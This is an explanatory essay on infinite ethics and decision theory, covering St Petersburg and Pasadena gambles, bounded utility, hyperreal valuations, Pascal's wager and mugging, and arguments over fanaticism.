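Simplicity weights favour some people for no good reason. Nebel's *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (*Noûs*, 2026) argues that an important approach to ethics, from the economist John Harsanyi, cannot avoid favouring someone. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the overall ranking of prospects obeys expected utility theory and respects what is better for each individual, it must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. With finitely many people, equal weights are the natural choice.

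Many philosophers think that concern for people's well-being should be impartial, so that it doesn't favour some individuals over others, and *agent-neutral*, so that it gives everyone the same aim. Nebel finds that a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

The lottery gives an idea of why unequal concern helps. If person *n* has weight 1/2ⁿ, the weighted total in state *n* equals person *n*'s expected gain, 1 + 1/2ⁿ. This is positive in every state, so statewise dominance now favours the lottery, as ex ante Pareto does. But person 1 counts twice as much as person 2 and about a thousand times as much as person 11.

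If everyone had to share one aim with such weights, it would favour the same people from everybody's point of view, and there is no reason why it should favour person 1. Nebel concludes that on the individualistic approach value must be fundamentally *agent-relative*, meaning that what is best can differ from one agent to another. For example, in a row of people that is endless in both directions, each person could give herself a weight of 1 and halve the weight with each step away from her. Her weights would add up to 3, and everyone would follow the same rule but favour different people. This resembles the discount for distance that Parfit thought nobody would defend, but it follows from a demand for rational concern rather than from indifference to strangers.

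Agent-relative aims can be self-defeating. Suppose two people are ten places apart in the row, and each gives the other a weight of 1 in 1,024. Each can gain 1 unit by making the other lose 100. Each counts the other's loss as only about 0.1 units, so both take the gain. Both then end up 99 units worse off, which is worse by either person's weights. Slower discounting would protect these two, but any weights with a finite sum must shrink towards zero for people far enough away, so the same thing can happen between people that far apart.

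## Gambles with finite prizes and infinite expected value

The St Petersburg gamble pays 2ⁿ units of utility if a fair coin first lands heads on toss *n*. Its expected utility is infinite, but it pays only 2 half the time, and more than 25 only one time in sixteen. According to Sprenger and Heesen's *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, most people would not pay more than 25 dollars for a ticket if the prizes were in dollars. An agent who values every dollar equally and maximises expected utility would pay everything she has.

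Suppose she owns a ticket and someone offers to toss another coin and tear the ticket up on tails. Half of +∞ is +∞, so by expected utility she has no reason to object, or to prefer a ticket with doubled prizes. If she thinks there is a one in a billion chance that somebody will give her a ticket whichever job she takes, every job has an expected utility of +∞, so they all tie.

Such gambles also occur outside casinos. One example is a future with an unknown yearly risk of extinction. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, an unfinished note, argues that if a machine considers all computable worlds and has no limit on its utility, the expected utility of every option diverges. Statisticians often replace distributions that have an infinite mean with ones that are easier to work with, but Ord warns that the replacements systematically underestimate extreme events.

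### The Pasadena game

In *Vexing expectations* (2004), Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced two games that make the problem worse. In the Pasadena game, if the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is odd and loses 2ⁿ/*n* when *n* is even. The Altadena game raises every payoff by 1.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
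| St Petersburg prize | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Pasadena prize | 2 | −2 | 2.67 | −4 | 6.4 |
| Altadena prize | 3 | −1 | 3.67 | −3 | 7.4 |
| Pasadena prize × probability | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

The last row is the series that, by Riemann's theorem, can be reordered to give any sum. It adds up to about 0.69 in the order of the tosses, and to about 1.04 with two wins taken for every loss (1 + ⅓ − ½ + ⅕ + 1/7 − ¼ + ...).

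A wheel with infinitely many sectors could offer the same prizes with the same probabilities as the tosses, and its maker could paint the sectors in any order, though the order of the tosses may look like the natural one. Nover and Hájek hold that no order is privileged, so the game has no expected value. *Putting Expectations in Order*, a reply to them, argues that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order and that the real problem is too many conflicting verdicts. The wheel makes this sensitivity hard to accept for an agent who cares only about what she might win and how likely it is, because rearranging the sectors changes neither.

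Altadena pays 1 more than Pasadena however the coin lands, so it is clearly better. Expected utility does not rank it higher, because neither game has an expectation. The axioms behind expected utility do not require that ranking either, because Terrence Fine proved that they are consistent with any finite values for Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg (reported in Hájek and Nover 2008, *Complex Expectations*). An agent could satisfy the axioms and value Pasadena above the other two games, even though on the same tosses Pasadena always pays less than Altadena and never pays more than St Petersburg.

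### Putting a limit on utility

In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli answered the St Petersburg problem by arguing that extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) works through his proposal that the utility of *x* dollars is the natural logarithm of *x*. The ticket's expected utility is then 2 ln 2, or ln 4, so the ticket is as good as 4 dollars for certain. This solves the problem only for those particular prizes. If the prize on toss *n* is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, its utility is 2ⁿ, and the expected utility is infinite again.

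A fixed upper limit on utility works for any prizes. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more than 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The first 40 tosses still contribute 1 each. Any later ending is worth 2⁴⁰ and has a total probability of 1/2⁴⁰, which contributes 1 more:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{40}\frac{1}{2^n}\cdot 2^n+\frac{1}{2^{40}}\cdot 2^{40}=41$$

A 50% chance of getting the ticket is now worth 20.5, and the version with doubled prizes is worth 80. The exact limit has little effect on the price, since raising it to 2⁸⁰ only raises the ticket's value to 81.

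The Pasadena game also gets a value, which depends on where gains and losses stop counting. If both stop at 2⁴⁰, the game is worth about 0.69. Lowering only the limit on losses to 2²⁰ raises the value to about 0.99, and lowering only the limit on gains to 2²⁰ reduces it to about 0.40. Sprenger and Heesen accept that the price of a single game will vary with the agent.

They also offer a more general reason for a limit, from the economist Robert Aumann. Without one, an agent with a long and happy life ahead of her should be willing to lose everything she values for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of something good enough. Aumann thought that no rational agent would accept this gamble. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust such intuitions because people judge large quantities poorly. In one experiment, people asked to save 2,000 birds offered the same amount as others asked to save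 20,000.

Economists' proofs often require a limit on utility or a similar condition. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, showed how to drop the limit from several classic derivations of expected utility, as long as every gamble has a finite mean. This condition allows normal distributions but excludes the St Petersburg gamble. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) proved that, under four assumptions, a best act exists even when the act changes the probabilities. One of these assumptions also excludes the St Petersburg gamble.

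Ord objects that a limit changes an agent's values in cases that have nothing to do with infinity. An agent with a limit cannot hold that an extra happy life is equally valuable however many others there are. The limit need not be a sudden cut-off. Suppose that the value of saving *N* lives is

$$u(N)=\frac{N}{N+1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Each further life adds some value, so the agent still ranks guaranteed outcomes by the number of lives saved. But saving a billion lives has a value of 0.5, and the value of saving any number of lives stays below 1. She would therefore rather save a billion for certain than take a 49 per cent chance of saving a trillion, or any larger number. Many people would reject that preference even if they had never heard of the St Petersburg game.

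The philosopher Vann McGee pointed out that a limit on utility also affects how someone plans a long life. If her total utility has a limit, she should be willing to give up a thousand years of bliss, starting at some sufficiently distant date, for a Snickers bar today. The example assumes that the chocolate adds the same utility whatever happens later. A case from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne avoids that assumption. In it, Methuselah says that for any chance *p* above zero, enough extra years would make him prefer a chance *p* of living them to one dollar for certain. His preferences seem reasonable, but no utility function with a limit can represent them unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better for him than a dollar, which is not what he means.

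### Comparing gambles state by state

Philosophers who want to keep unlimited utility have tried to rank the gambles without first giving each a total. The method in Mark Colyvan's *Relative Expectation Theory* (2008) resembles the sum of differences, with states of the world in place of people. For acts *a* and *b*,

$$REU(a,b)=\sum_s p(s)\,\bigl[u(a,s)-u(b,s)\bigr]$$

and *a* is better if the sum is positive in every order. Altadena beats Pasadena by ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 1 + ... = 1. The same sum puts Colyvan's Petrograd game, which is St Petersburg with 1 added to each prize, ahead of St Petersburg by 1. A St Petersburg ticket beats half a chance of the same ticket, and it also beats any fixed amount, by an infinite margin in both cases.

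Meacham's *Difference Minimizing Theory* describes three gaps in the method. It applies only when the agent's act does not affect the probabilities of the states. It does not rank Pasadena against doing nothing, because the difference between them is the Pasadena game itself. And if Altadena and Pasadena use separate coins, their prizes no longer line up, the differences are infinite in both directions, and the comparison fails. This last gap is serious, because it is hard to believe that Altadena stops being better when the two games use separate coins.

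Meacham's repair is to line up the prizes themselves. He arranges each gamble's possible results from worst to best along a scale from 0 to 1, giving each a width equal to its probability, and then measures the area between the two profiles:

$$\int_0^1 \bigl[u_a(x)-u_b(x)\bigr]\,dx$$

Altadena's profile is 1 unit higher than Pasadena's at every point, whichever coins decide the results, so Altadena is better by 1. The method also treats any two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities as equally good.

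That last feature causes a problem when utility is unlimited. Suppose C is an ordinary St Petersburg ticket, and we toss one more coin. Ticket A pays 2 if the coin lands heads and twice C's prize if it lands tails, while ticket B does the reverse. A and B each have a half chance of paying 2, a quarter chance of paying 4, an eighth of paying 8 and so on, just like C. But together they always pay 2 more than two copies of C. If all three tickets are equally good, the value of a pair of tickets can't be the sum of their separate values. In *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane conclude that a coherent agent will not be indifferent between all such gambles. Meacham keeps the indifference and rejects arguments of this type against it. Colyvan's method leaves A and C unranked, because A's possible gains over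 C and its possible losses both have an infinite expectation.

### The average of many plays

An agent could also value a gamble by its average payoff over many plays. Easwaran's *Strong and weak expectations* applies this idea to the Pasadena game. As the number of plays grows, the chance that the average payoff differs from about 0.69 by more than any fixed margin shrinks towards zero. Easwaran calls 0.69 the game's *weak expectation*; the Altadena game's is 1.69. Someone who keeps buying Pasadena tickets at slightly more than 0.69 will very probably end up behind, and Easwaran takes this as a reason to value a single ticket at 0.69 too.

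The St Petersburg gamble has no weak expectation, because its typical average payout over n plays grows roughly as log₂ n, from about 10 after a thousand plays to about 20 after a million. Bartha (2016) proved in *Making Do Without Expectations* that some Pasadena-like gambles also have no weak expectation.

Even where a weak expectation exists, the average payoff never settles down. If someone played the Pasadena game forever, then with probability 1 the average would at some point exceed any given number and at another point fall below it, because every so often a single enormous gain or loss outweighs everything before it. The weak expectation describes what is likely at a given stage, so an agent who relies on it must be willing to disregard unlikely results. Sprenger and Heesen object that disregarding only the largest losses, however improbable, would make the game infinitely good,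 and disregarding only the largest gains would make it infinitely bad. Disregarding both evenly gives 0.69, but that choice is as arbitrary as choosing an order for the sum.

It is also doubtful that the average of many plays is a good guide to one play. Alexander (2011) argues in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that it can be a very poor guide in a modified Pasadena game. Critics also find the inference weak because a person who plays once gets only one prize, so a large prize has no others to offset it, as it would over a long series.

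Sprenger and Heesen give weak expectations a narrower role. They prove that agents with different utility functions, all continuous, increasing and bounded, will come to agree on a price for the average payoff of a long series of plays. For the Pasadena game, that price approaches 0.69. The agents may still disagree about a single play.

Easwaran later proposed a method that does not rely on repeated play, which Meacham adopts in modified form. It calculates the expected value while leaving out every gain or loss larger than some threshold, then raises the threshold. With a threshold of 2.5, only the first two Pasadena prizes count, and the total is 1 − ½ = 0.5. With a threshold of 5, the first four count, and the total is about 0.58. As the threshold grows, the totals approach 0.69. But in some other games, adding the same amount to every prize can determine whether the totals approach a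 single value, so the method needs a further condition to exclude those games.

### An infinite price

Ord assigns the St Petersburg ticket a hyperreal value. He goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, 4, ... and at each level adds the prize times its probability. Only the levels 2, 4, 8, 16, ... contribute, so the running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, .... This sequence represents the number ⌊log₂ ω⌋, where ω is the infinite number represented by 1, 2, 3, ... and the brackets mean rounding down. This value is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A chance *p* of getting the ticket is worth exactly *p* times as much as the ticket.

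Adding the St Petersburg game's expected value toss by toss gives running totals of 1, 2, 3, ... and so a value of ω, which is vastly larger than the value Ord gets by adding by utility level. Ord's method can also rank a better game lower. The Petrograd game has prizes of 3, 5, 9, ... instead of 2, 4, 8, ... and so pays more than St Petersburg on every sequence of tosses. Up to level 8, three St Petersburg prizes count, for a total of 3, but only two Petrograd prizes do, for a total of 2.75. At level 9 the third Petrograd prize also counts, and Petrograd leads by 3.875 to 3. Petrograd is behind at every power of two and ahead at all other levels from 3 on, so it ranks lower on any ultrafilter that treats the powers of two as a large set. Ord accepts only what holds on every ultrafilter, which leaves the two games unranked.

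Ord acknowledges a related flaw, that doubling every prize does not exactly double the value. He suggests adding up over probability instead, from the worst result to the best, much as Meacham does. Adding 1 to every prize would then raise the value by 1, apart from an infinitesimal. He describes this approach as promising but has not yet worked it out in full.

| Method | St Petersburg | Pasadena | Altadena |
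|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | +∞ | Undefined | Undefined |
| Utility limited to ±2⁴⁰ | 41 | About 0.69 | About 1.69 |
| Relative expectations | Better than any fixed amount | Not ranked against any fixed amount | 1 better than Pasadena on the same coin |
| Weak expectations | None | About 0.69 | About 1.69 |
| Hyperreals, by utility level | ⌊log₂ ω⌋ | About 0.69 | About 1.69 |

Ord does not discuss the last two games. Their hyperreal values come from adding gains and losses together in order of size, which gives the same answers as Easwaran's later method, apart from an infinitesimal difference.

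### A ticket better than anything it can pay

Russell and Isaacs argue that no number, of any kind, can be the right price for a St Petersburg ticket. Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally. If the game stopped after *n* tosses, it would be worth *n* dollars to her. The full game is better than the shortened game for every *n*, so any finite price is too low. But suppose she owned something worth more than every finite amount, such as a priceless artwork. The ticket is certain to pay a finite prize, so she would be better off keeping the artwork however the coin landed, and any infinite price is therefore too high.

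Lin's preferences also cost her money. She owns ticket A. A stranger across town offers her 100 dollars plus ticket B, a St Petersburg ticket on a different coin, in exchange for it. The ride costs 50 dollars, so going and swapping looks like a good plan. When she arrives, she learns that ticket B has won 16 dollars. The swap would now get her 116 dollars, and ticket A is worth more to her than any finite amount, so she goes home with ticket A and 50 dollars less than she started with.

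She would have turned back whatever ticket B had won, and she could have known this before she left. Even if she plans ahead, she loses money in a variant of the story. The stranger is coming to tell her what ticket A has won, and will then let her swap it for ticket B for 100 dollars. Lin knows that she would accept after hearing any result. Before hearing it, she prefers ticket A minus 50 dollars to ticket B minus 100 dollars, so she pays 50 dollars to avoid the meeting. She could have kept both ticket A and the 50 dollars by hearing the result and refusing the swap.

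Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. According to this principle, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it must be at least as good overall, even when there are infinitely many answers. Given any result for ticket A, Lin prefers B, and given any result for ticket B, she prefers A, but she can't prefer each to the other overall. The version for finitely many answers is a central principle of ordinary decision theory. People defend it on the grounds that one should not choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another available plan, or pay to avoid free information, and these reasons do not depend on how many answers there are. Replying that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, each acting rationally, would undermine the finite principle just as much.

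A limit on utility is enough to satisfy the infinite principle, but Russell and Isaacs show that it is not required. The principle excludes only an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. Suppose Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and she prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to a certain trip to the park. The aquarium is infinitely better for her than the park, but nobody can build a St Petersburg gamble from her three outcomes. In *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, Russell proves that preferences the principle permits can always be represented by lists of bounded numbers. The agent compares prospects by the first entry on which their expectations differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter on which they differ.

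This does not help Methuselah, whose preferences do allow endless doubling. Russell and Isaacs find those preferences perfectly reasonable, along with similar ones about saving very large numbers of people. But they are also unwilling to give up the principle, and they admit they are not sure what to think.

Ord accepts that his theory is open to their objection. An immortal might have good days on days 2, 4, 8, 16, ... and neutral days otherwise. Ord's theory values her life at exactly ⌊log₂ ω⌋, the same infinite value it gives a St Petersburg ticket. It therefore implies that she should be indifferent between the two, even though the ticket is certain to yield a finite prize and she would regret the exchange whatever the prize was.

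He first replies that a finite price is no better. For any finite price, there is a version of the game that stops after a fixed number of tosses and is worth more than that price, but is still worse than the full game. He considers denying that any guaranteed outcome can have a value like ⌊log₂ ω⌋, so that the ticket would rank above all finite outcomes and below all infinite ones. But on his theory, endless lives like the immortal's do have such values, so this would require different rules for chance and for time. His best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible prizes. He points to Cain's case of spreading suffering, where similar reasoning also has to fail somewhere.

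The comparison with Cain's case offers little reassurance. In his case, counting by days and counting by people give opposite answers, so one of them must be rejected. In the ticket's case, the immortal's life is better than the ticket's prize in every state of the world, and the only consideration against preferring it is a method of assigning numbers. Ord himself treats violations of statewise dominance as a serious fault in the standard theory. An agent who only ranks gambles can avoid this part of the problem by placing the ticket above every finite prize and below every infinite one. She would still make Lin's trip, because that requires only that she prefer the ticket to each of its possible prizes.

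## A tiny chance of an infinite reward

A St Petersburg gamble never pays more than a finite prize. In the wager that Blaise Pascal described in the seventeenth century, one of the prizes is itself infinite. Someone who does not know whether God exists must choose whether to live as a believer. If she believes and God exists, she will spend eternity in heaven. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, examines a version in which everything else she might get is finite:

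| | God exists (chance *p*) | God does not exist (chance 1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | +∞ | *f*₁ |
| Do not believe | *f*₂ | *f*₃ |

The expected utility of believing is *p* × (+∞) + (1 − *p*) × *f*₁, which is +∞ for every *p* above zero. The expected utility of not believing is finite. By the standard rule, she should believe, however unlikely she thinks God's existence is and however much she would enjoy a life without religion.

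Bostrom points out that this reasoning also makes the questionable assumptions that she has no chance of an infinite good if she declines and that believing cannot bring her an infinite harm.

### Die rolls and finer infinities

She could roll a die and believe only if it lands on six. *Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* credits this kind of strategy to Duff (1986) and Hájek. One sixth of +∞ is +∞, so rolling the die has the same expected value as believing outright. Ignoring religion and going to the pub also has infinite expected value if there is a one in a billion chance that she meets a missionary there and becomes a believer. Almost anything she does has some chance of leading her to believe, so the wager gives her no reason to prefer one act to another.

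*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends the argument against this objection. If she doesn't roll a six, she faces the original choice again, and rolling again has an infinite expectation while giving up has a finite one. The chance of no six in 25 rolls is about 1 per cent, so she will probably end up believing if she keeps following the rule. But before the first roll, she is still indifferent between being certain to believe and only having a chance of believing, which is the verdict that seemed wrong.

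A finer scale of infinite values breaks the tie. On Ord's hyperreal scale, an eternity in heaven might be worth *k*ω, where ω is the value of an endless life worth one unit a day. Believing is then worth about *pk*ω, rolling the die about *pk*ω/6, and going to the pub about *pk*ω/1,000,000,000. All three values are infinite, but believing is infinitely better than either alternative. Ord adds that Hájek's reasoning violates statewise dominance, because someone who believes outright does at least as well as the die-roller however the die lands, and might do infinitely better.

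*Taking stock of infinite value* (Bartha, 2007) reaches a similar result by measuring utilities relative to one another. Hájek had argued that such reformulations are philosophically unsatisfying and unfaithful to Pascal, who wrote that adding one to infinity does not increase it. On the hyperreal scale, heaven plus one more good day is better than heaven alone. This may misrepresent heaven, but it does not make the die roll any more sensible.

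### Rival gods

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager is that the same argument works for any other god who offers an infinite reward. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Pascal's Wager* traces this objection to Denis Diderot, the French Enlightenment writer. Gods who offer only finite rewards do not matter here, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* suggests that Kali and Odin can be ignored for this reason.

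With ordinary infinities, believing in any of the remaining gods has the same expected value. With hyperreals, the agent can compare these options, but she needs to know more than how likely each god is to exist. Suppose god A exists with probability 0.02 and god B with probability 0.01, and each rewards only his own followers.

| What the gods offer | Worship A | Worship B |
|---|---|---|
| Both offer *k*ω | 0.02*k*ω | 0.01*k*ω |
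| B offers 3*k*ω instead | 0.02*k*ω | 0.03*k*ω |
| A also punishes B's followers with −2*k*ω | 0.02*k*ω | −0.01*k*ω |

In the last row, with ordinary infinities, B's followers would have some chance of +∞ and some chance of −∞, so their expected value would be undefined. The hyperreals give a definite answer, but it depends on whether B's heaven is three times as good as A's and on how bad A's hell is. The agent can at least look for evidence about which religion is true, but it is hard to imagine what would count as evidence about how many times better one heaven is than the other.

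### Fanaticism without God

The same reasoning works without gods. Harris, in a *Summary* of a paper by Wilkinson, describes someone with £1,500 to give away. One charity distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with the money. The other wants to simulate brains on computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely, but admits that this is probably physically impossible. If the donation has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of creating an endless good life worth ω, its expected value is ω/10³⁰, which is more than the value of saving any finite number of lives.

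The argument also works with a finite reward. If the simulation would last only 10⁴⁰ years, the donation would still produce an expected 10 billion years of good life. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defends the general principle that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some finite good so large that having it with that probability is better than having the smaller good for certain.

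In mild cases, people accept that a small chance of preventing great harm can justify a certain sacrifice. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives the example of Kayla, who misses her mother's birthday because her cough might be COVID-19 and her grandfather will be there. She thinks the cough is probably nothing, so staying away will probably do no good, but it still seems right. Russell compares this with Bostrom's 2003 calculation that, if the future holds at least 10²⁹ lives, reducing the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10²⁴ would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives directly. Acting on that calculation would mean letting a hundred thousand people die for something that will almost certainly make no difference.

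According to the forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing*, maximising expected value leads to fanaticism for utilitarians and also for people who care about average welfare, equality, or only the worst-off person, because on each of these views there is no limit to how good an outcome can be.

A fanatical agent is easy to exploit. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a woman for her wallet. He promises to return tomorrow and use magic to give her 10¹⁸ extra happy days. She thinks the chance of this is 1 in 10¹⁵, and the wallet is worth one happy day to her. Handing it over has an expected gain of 1,000 days, so she should do it. If she decides the chance is only 1 in 10²⁵, he can restore the same expected gain by promising her 10²⁸ days.

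She could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If the chance of getting *N* days is always less than 1/*N*, no promise is worth her wallet. An honest person may well doubt strangers' offers in this way. But this is a claim about evidence, and she is safe only if it holds for every possible source of enormous value, including physics.

### A thousand reasonable trades

Most people want to reject the mugger's offer while still accepting small risks for large gains. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard this is. In the paper's story, a dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to exchange it for a slightly riskier ticket with a much bigger prize. The devil then keeps offering further trades of the same kind. Suppose that each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.99.

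| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 500 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00004 |

Each trade looks excellent because it raises the expected number of years almost tenfold. But after a thousand trades, the man has exchanged a certain year of life for a ticket that leaves him with a more than 99.99 per cent chance of dying that night. More trades could make his chance of survival arbitrarily small.

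If each ticket is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. An agent who accepts this is what Beckstead and Thomas call *reckless* and Wilkinson calls fanatical. An agent who thinks that some trade is not worth making is *timid*. She would refuse that trade even if the devil multiplied the prize by a billion, because otherwise he could raise his offer and continue. The only other option is to deny transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to do this, although they think their paradox is a fair reason to take the idea more seriously.

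Anyone who is reckless about length of life will give up any finite life for any chance of immortality, however small. If a one in a trillion chance of some enormous finite life is better than a certain hundred years, the same chance of an endless life must be better still. This argument doesn't depend on expected utility.

### Refusing a trade

Suppose a timid agent refuses to trade a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 people for a 0.099 chance of saving any larger number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas argue against her with a raffle in which a winning ticket, with a chance of 0.1, starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. Someone offers to upgrade the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second upgrade raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a malfunction to 998. After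 a thousand such upgrades, the machine saves nobody when it malfunctions and 10¹⁰⁰³ people otherwise, which gives the 0.099 chance that she refuses. She therefore has to reject at least one upgrade, even though each makes the machine save ten times as many people 99 times in a hundred and only one fewer when it malfunctions.

Her choices will also depend on places she cannot affect. Suppose there is a 0.099 chance that 1,000 happy people live in a distant galaxy, and she can choose between two ways of creating happy people here.

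| | Chance 0.099 | Chance 0.001 | Chance 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant people, whatever she does | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Small project adds | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Large project adds | 1 trillion | 0 | 0 |

The large project is 99 times as likely to succeed and creates a billion times as many people. But if we include the distant galaxy, the small project gives a 0.1 chance of 1,000 people and the large one a 0.099 chance of a trillion and a thousand. If she cares only about the total number of happy people, she must say that the large project is no better. This is hard to believe, since neither project has anything to do with that galaxy. Wilkinson similarly argues that whether to take a long shot today should not depend on how many people lived well in ancient Egypt.

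### The Indus Valley, and Russell's reply

Wilkinson thinks his best argument is about what an agent would learn from history. We know even less about the ancient Indus Valley than about ancient Egypt, so we are very uncertain how much good and bad it contained. Suppose an agent rejects fanaticism and refuses to give up 1 unit of value for a 0.01 chance of *N* units, however large *N* is. She then adds the unknown value of the Indus Valley to both options.

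The sure unit lifts the world's total past a given level only if the total would otherwise fall less than 1 unit short, which depends on the value of the Indus Valley's history. The long shot succeeds only one time in a hundred, but it then lifts the total past that level from up to *N* units short. If *N* is large enough and she is uncertain enough about the past, with a real chance of both extremely good and extremely bad histories, the long shot gives the world a better chance of passing any given level. Such an option is better according to stochastic dominance, a principle that nearly all decision theorists accept, so she ought to take the long shot.

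Suppose she could first spend years studying the Indus Valley. She already knows that, whatever she found, she would go back to preferring the sure unit, because the past would then be a known quantity, the same on both options. Wilkinson finds it absurd that she should take the long shot today when she would reject it after any possible discovery, and he thinks she should accept fanaticism instead.

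Russell shows that this argument undermines itself, because it relies on a principle that rules out fanaticism when combined with stochastic dominance. The principle is that if, for some question, one option is not better than another whatever the answer, it is not better overall. If enormous prizes can always make up for tiny chances, some gamble is better than every prize it can pay, as the St Petersburg ticket was for Lin. A second such gamble, with a separate coin and slightly higher prizes, is better than the first by stochastic dominance. But once the second gamble's result is known, its prize will be worse than the first gamble, whatever that prize is. So the fanatic faces the same kind of conflict as the agent in Wilkinson's story, between her judgements before and after learning something.

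The argument from distant galaxies has a similar weakness. It could be defended with the principle that we can always ignore whatever is the same on both options, but Russell shows that this principle conflicts with stochastic dominance. He uses the three St Petersburg tickets from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane's argument, with happy people as prizes, and lowers every prize of tickets A and B by 1, so that each is worse than ticket C. This principle implies that a copy of C here and another in a distant galaxy must be better than A here and B there. But the lowered A and B together always create exactly as many people as the two copies of C.

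Fanatics can avoid both contradictions by restricting these principles to gambles with finitely many outcomes, or to questions with finitely many answers. Russell proves that the restricted principles, with some further assumptions, still support fanaticism. But it is hard to say why distant galaxies should be irrelevant when a gamble has a billion outcomes and relevant when it has infinitely many. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, but his results considerably weaken the case for it. Much of its appeal was that it seemed to follow from simple principles with no exceptions, and those principles turn out to count against it.

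### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct way to reject fanaticism is to treat sufficiently unlikely outcomes as if they could not happen. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it. Beckstead and Thomas note that the simple version fails when every outcome is unlikely. If someone will live for a random length of time between zero and one year, every exact length has a probability of zero, so we would ignore every outcome. The advice also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. A half chance of ten happy years can also be described as a tiny chance of each of the countless ways those years could go, and we would then ignore all of them.

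They repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst ends of each gamble's range of outcomes, up to a fixed probability threshold, except to break ties. This avoids both problems but still gives strange results near the threshold. For example, creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

The rule also does little to protect the dying man. If he ignores chances below 1 in 10,000, he still makes the first 916 trades, because each leaves his chance of success above the threshold. He then stops with a 1 in 10,000 chance of 10⁹¹⁶ years, and is almost as certain to die that night as if he had made all thousand trades. A higher threshold would save him, but it would also require him to ignore risks that sensible people insure against.

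Small probabilities can also add up across people. Suppose each of a million donors has an independent one in ten million chance of preventing a disaster. If they all ignore such small chances, nobody gives, although together they would have had almost a one in ten chance of success. They could apply the threshold to the group's chance instead, but then each donor needs to know which group she belongs to.

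According to a forum *Summary* of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, discounting small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat longtermism. This seems right if the chance of human extinction is well above any reasonable threshold for discounting. That result may suit people who only want to avoid the mugging, but rejecting longtermism will require another argument.

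### Limits on what infinite stakes can demand

A limit on utility also stops the devil's trades, because the prizes eventually get close to the limit. In a forum discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, Wilkinson finds it at least a little plausible that people have such a limit for their own lives. He rejects a limit for morality because it would make the value of helping people depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. He says he would accept a moral version of Pascal's wager.

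Even someone who believes that value is limited may have reckless preferences if she is not certain of it. Suppose she is 99 per cent confident that value is limited and 1 per cent confident that it is not. Many philosophers think she should treat this like any other uncertainty, weighting each theory's utilities by her confidence in it and adding them up. But the sum of a limited quantity and one per cent of an unlimited one is unlimited, so her combined preferences are reckless. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a problem for that approach to moral uncertainty. She could instead act on whichever theory she finds most probable, but then she would ignore the other theory even if she were 49 per cent confident in it.

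One rule Bostrom considers for choosing acts gives priority to infinite stakes, but it makes the agent fanatical. Another is to ignore infinite possibilities, which he calls wearing "infinity shades". This blocks Pascal's argument, but it distorts choices like the research council's and doesn't help against a mugger who promises a finite reward.

Ord, whose own theory is fanatical, doubts that a better theory of infinity would solve the problem, since very large finite stakes cause it too. He would treat the long shot like a generation's sacrifice for endless small gains, as better but not required. This is attractive when the agent herself would have to make the sacrifice. It helps much less with the choice between mosquito nets and simulated brains, because the donor gives away £1,500 either way and so cannot object that choosing the simulation charity is too great a sacrifice. If she may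 still choose the nets, it must be for some other reason, perhaps what she owes to the child who would otherwise get malaria.

### What a fanatic would do

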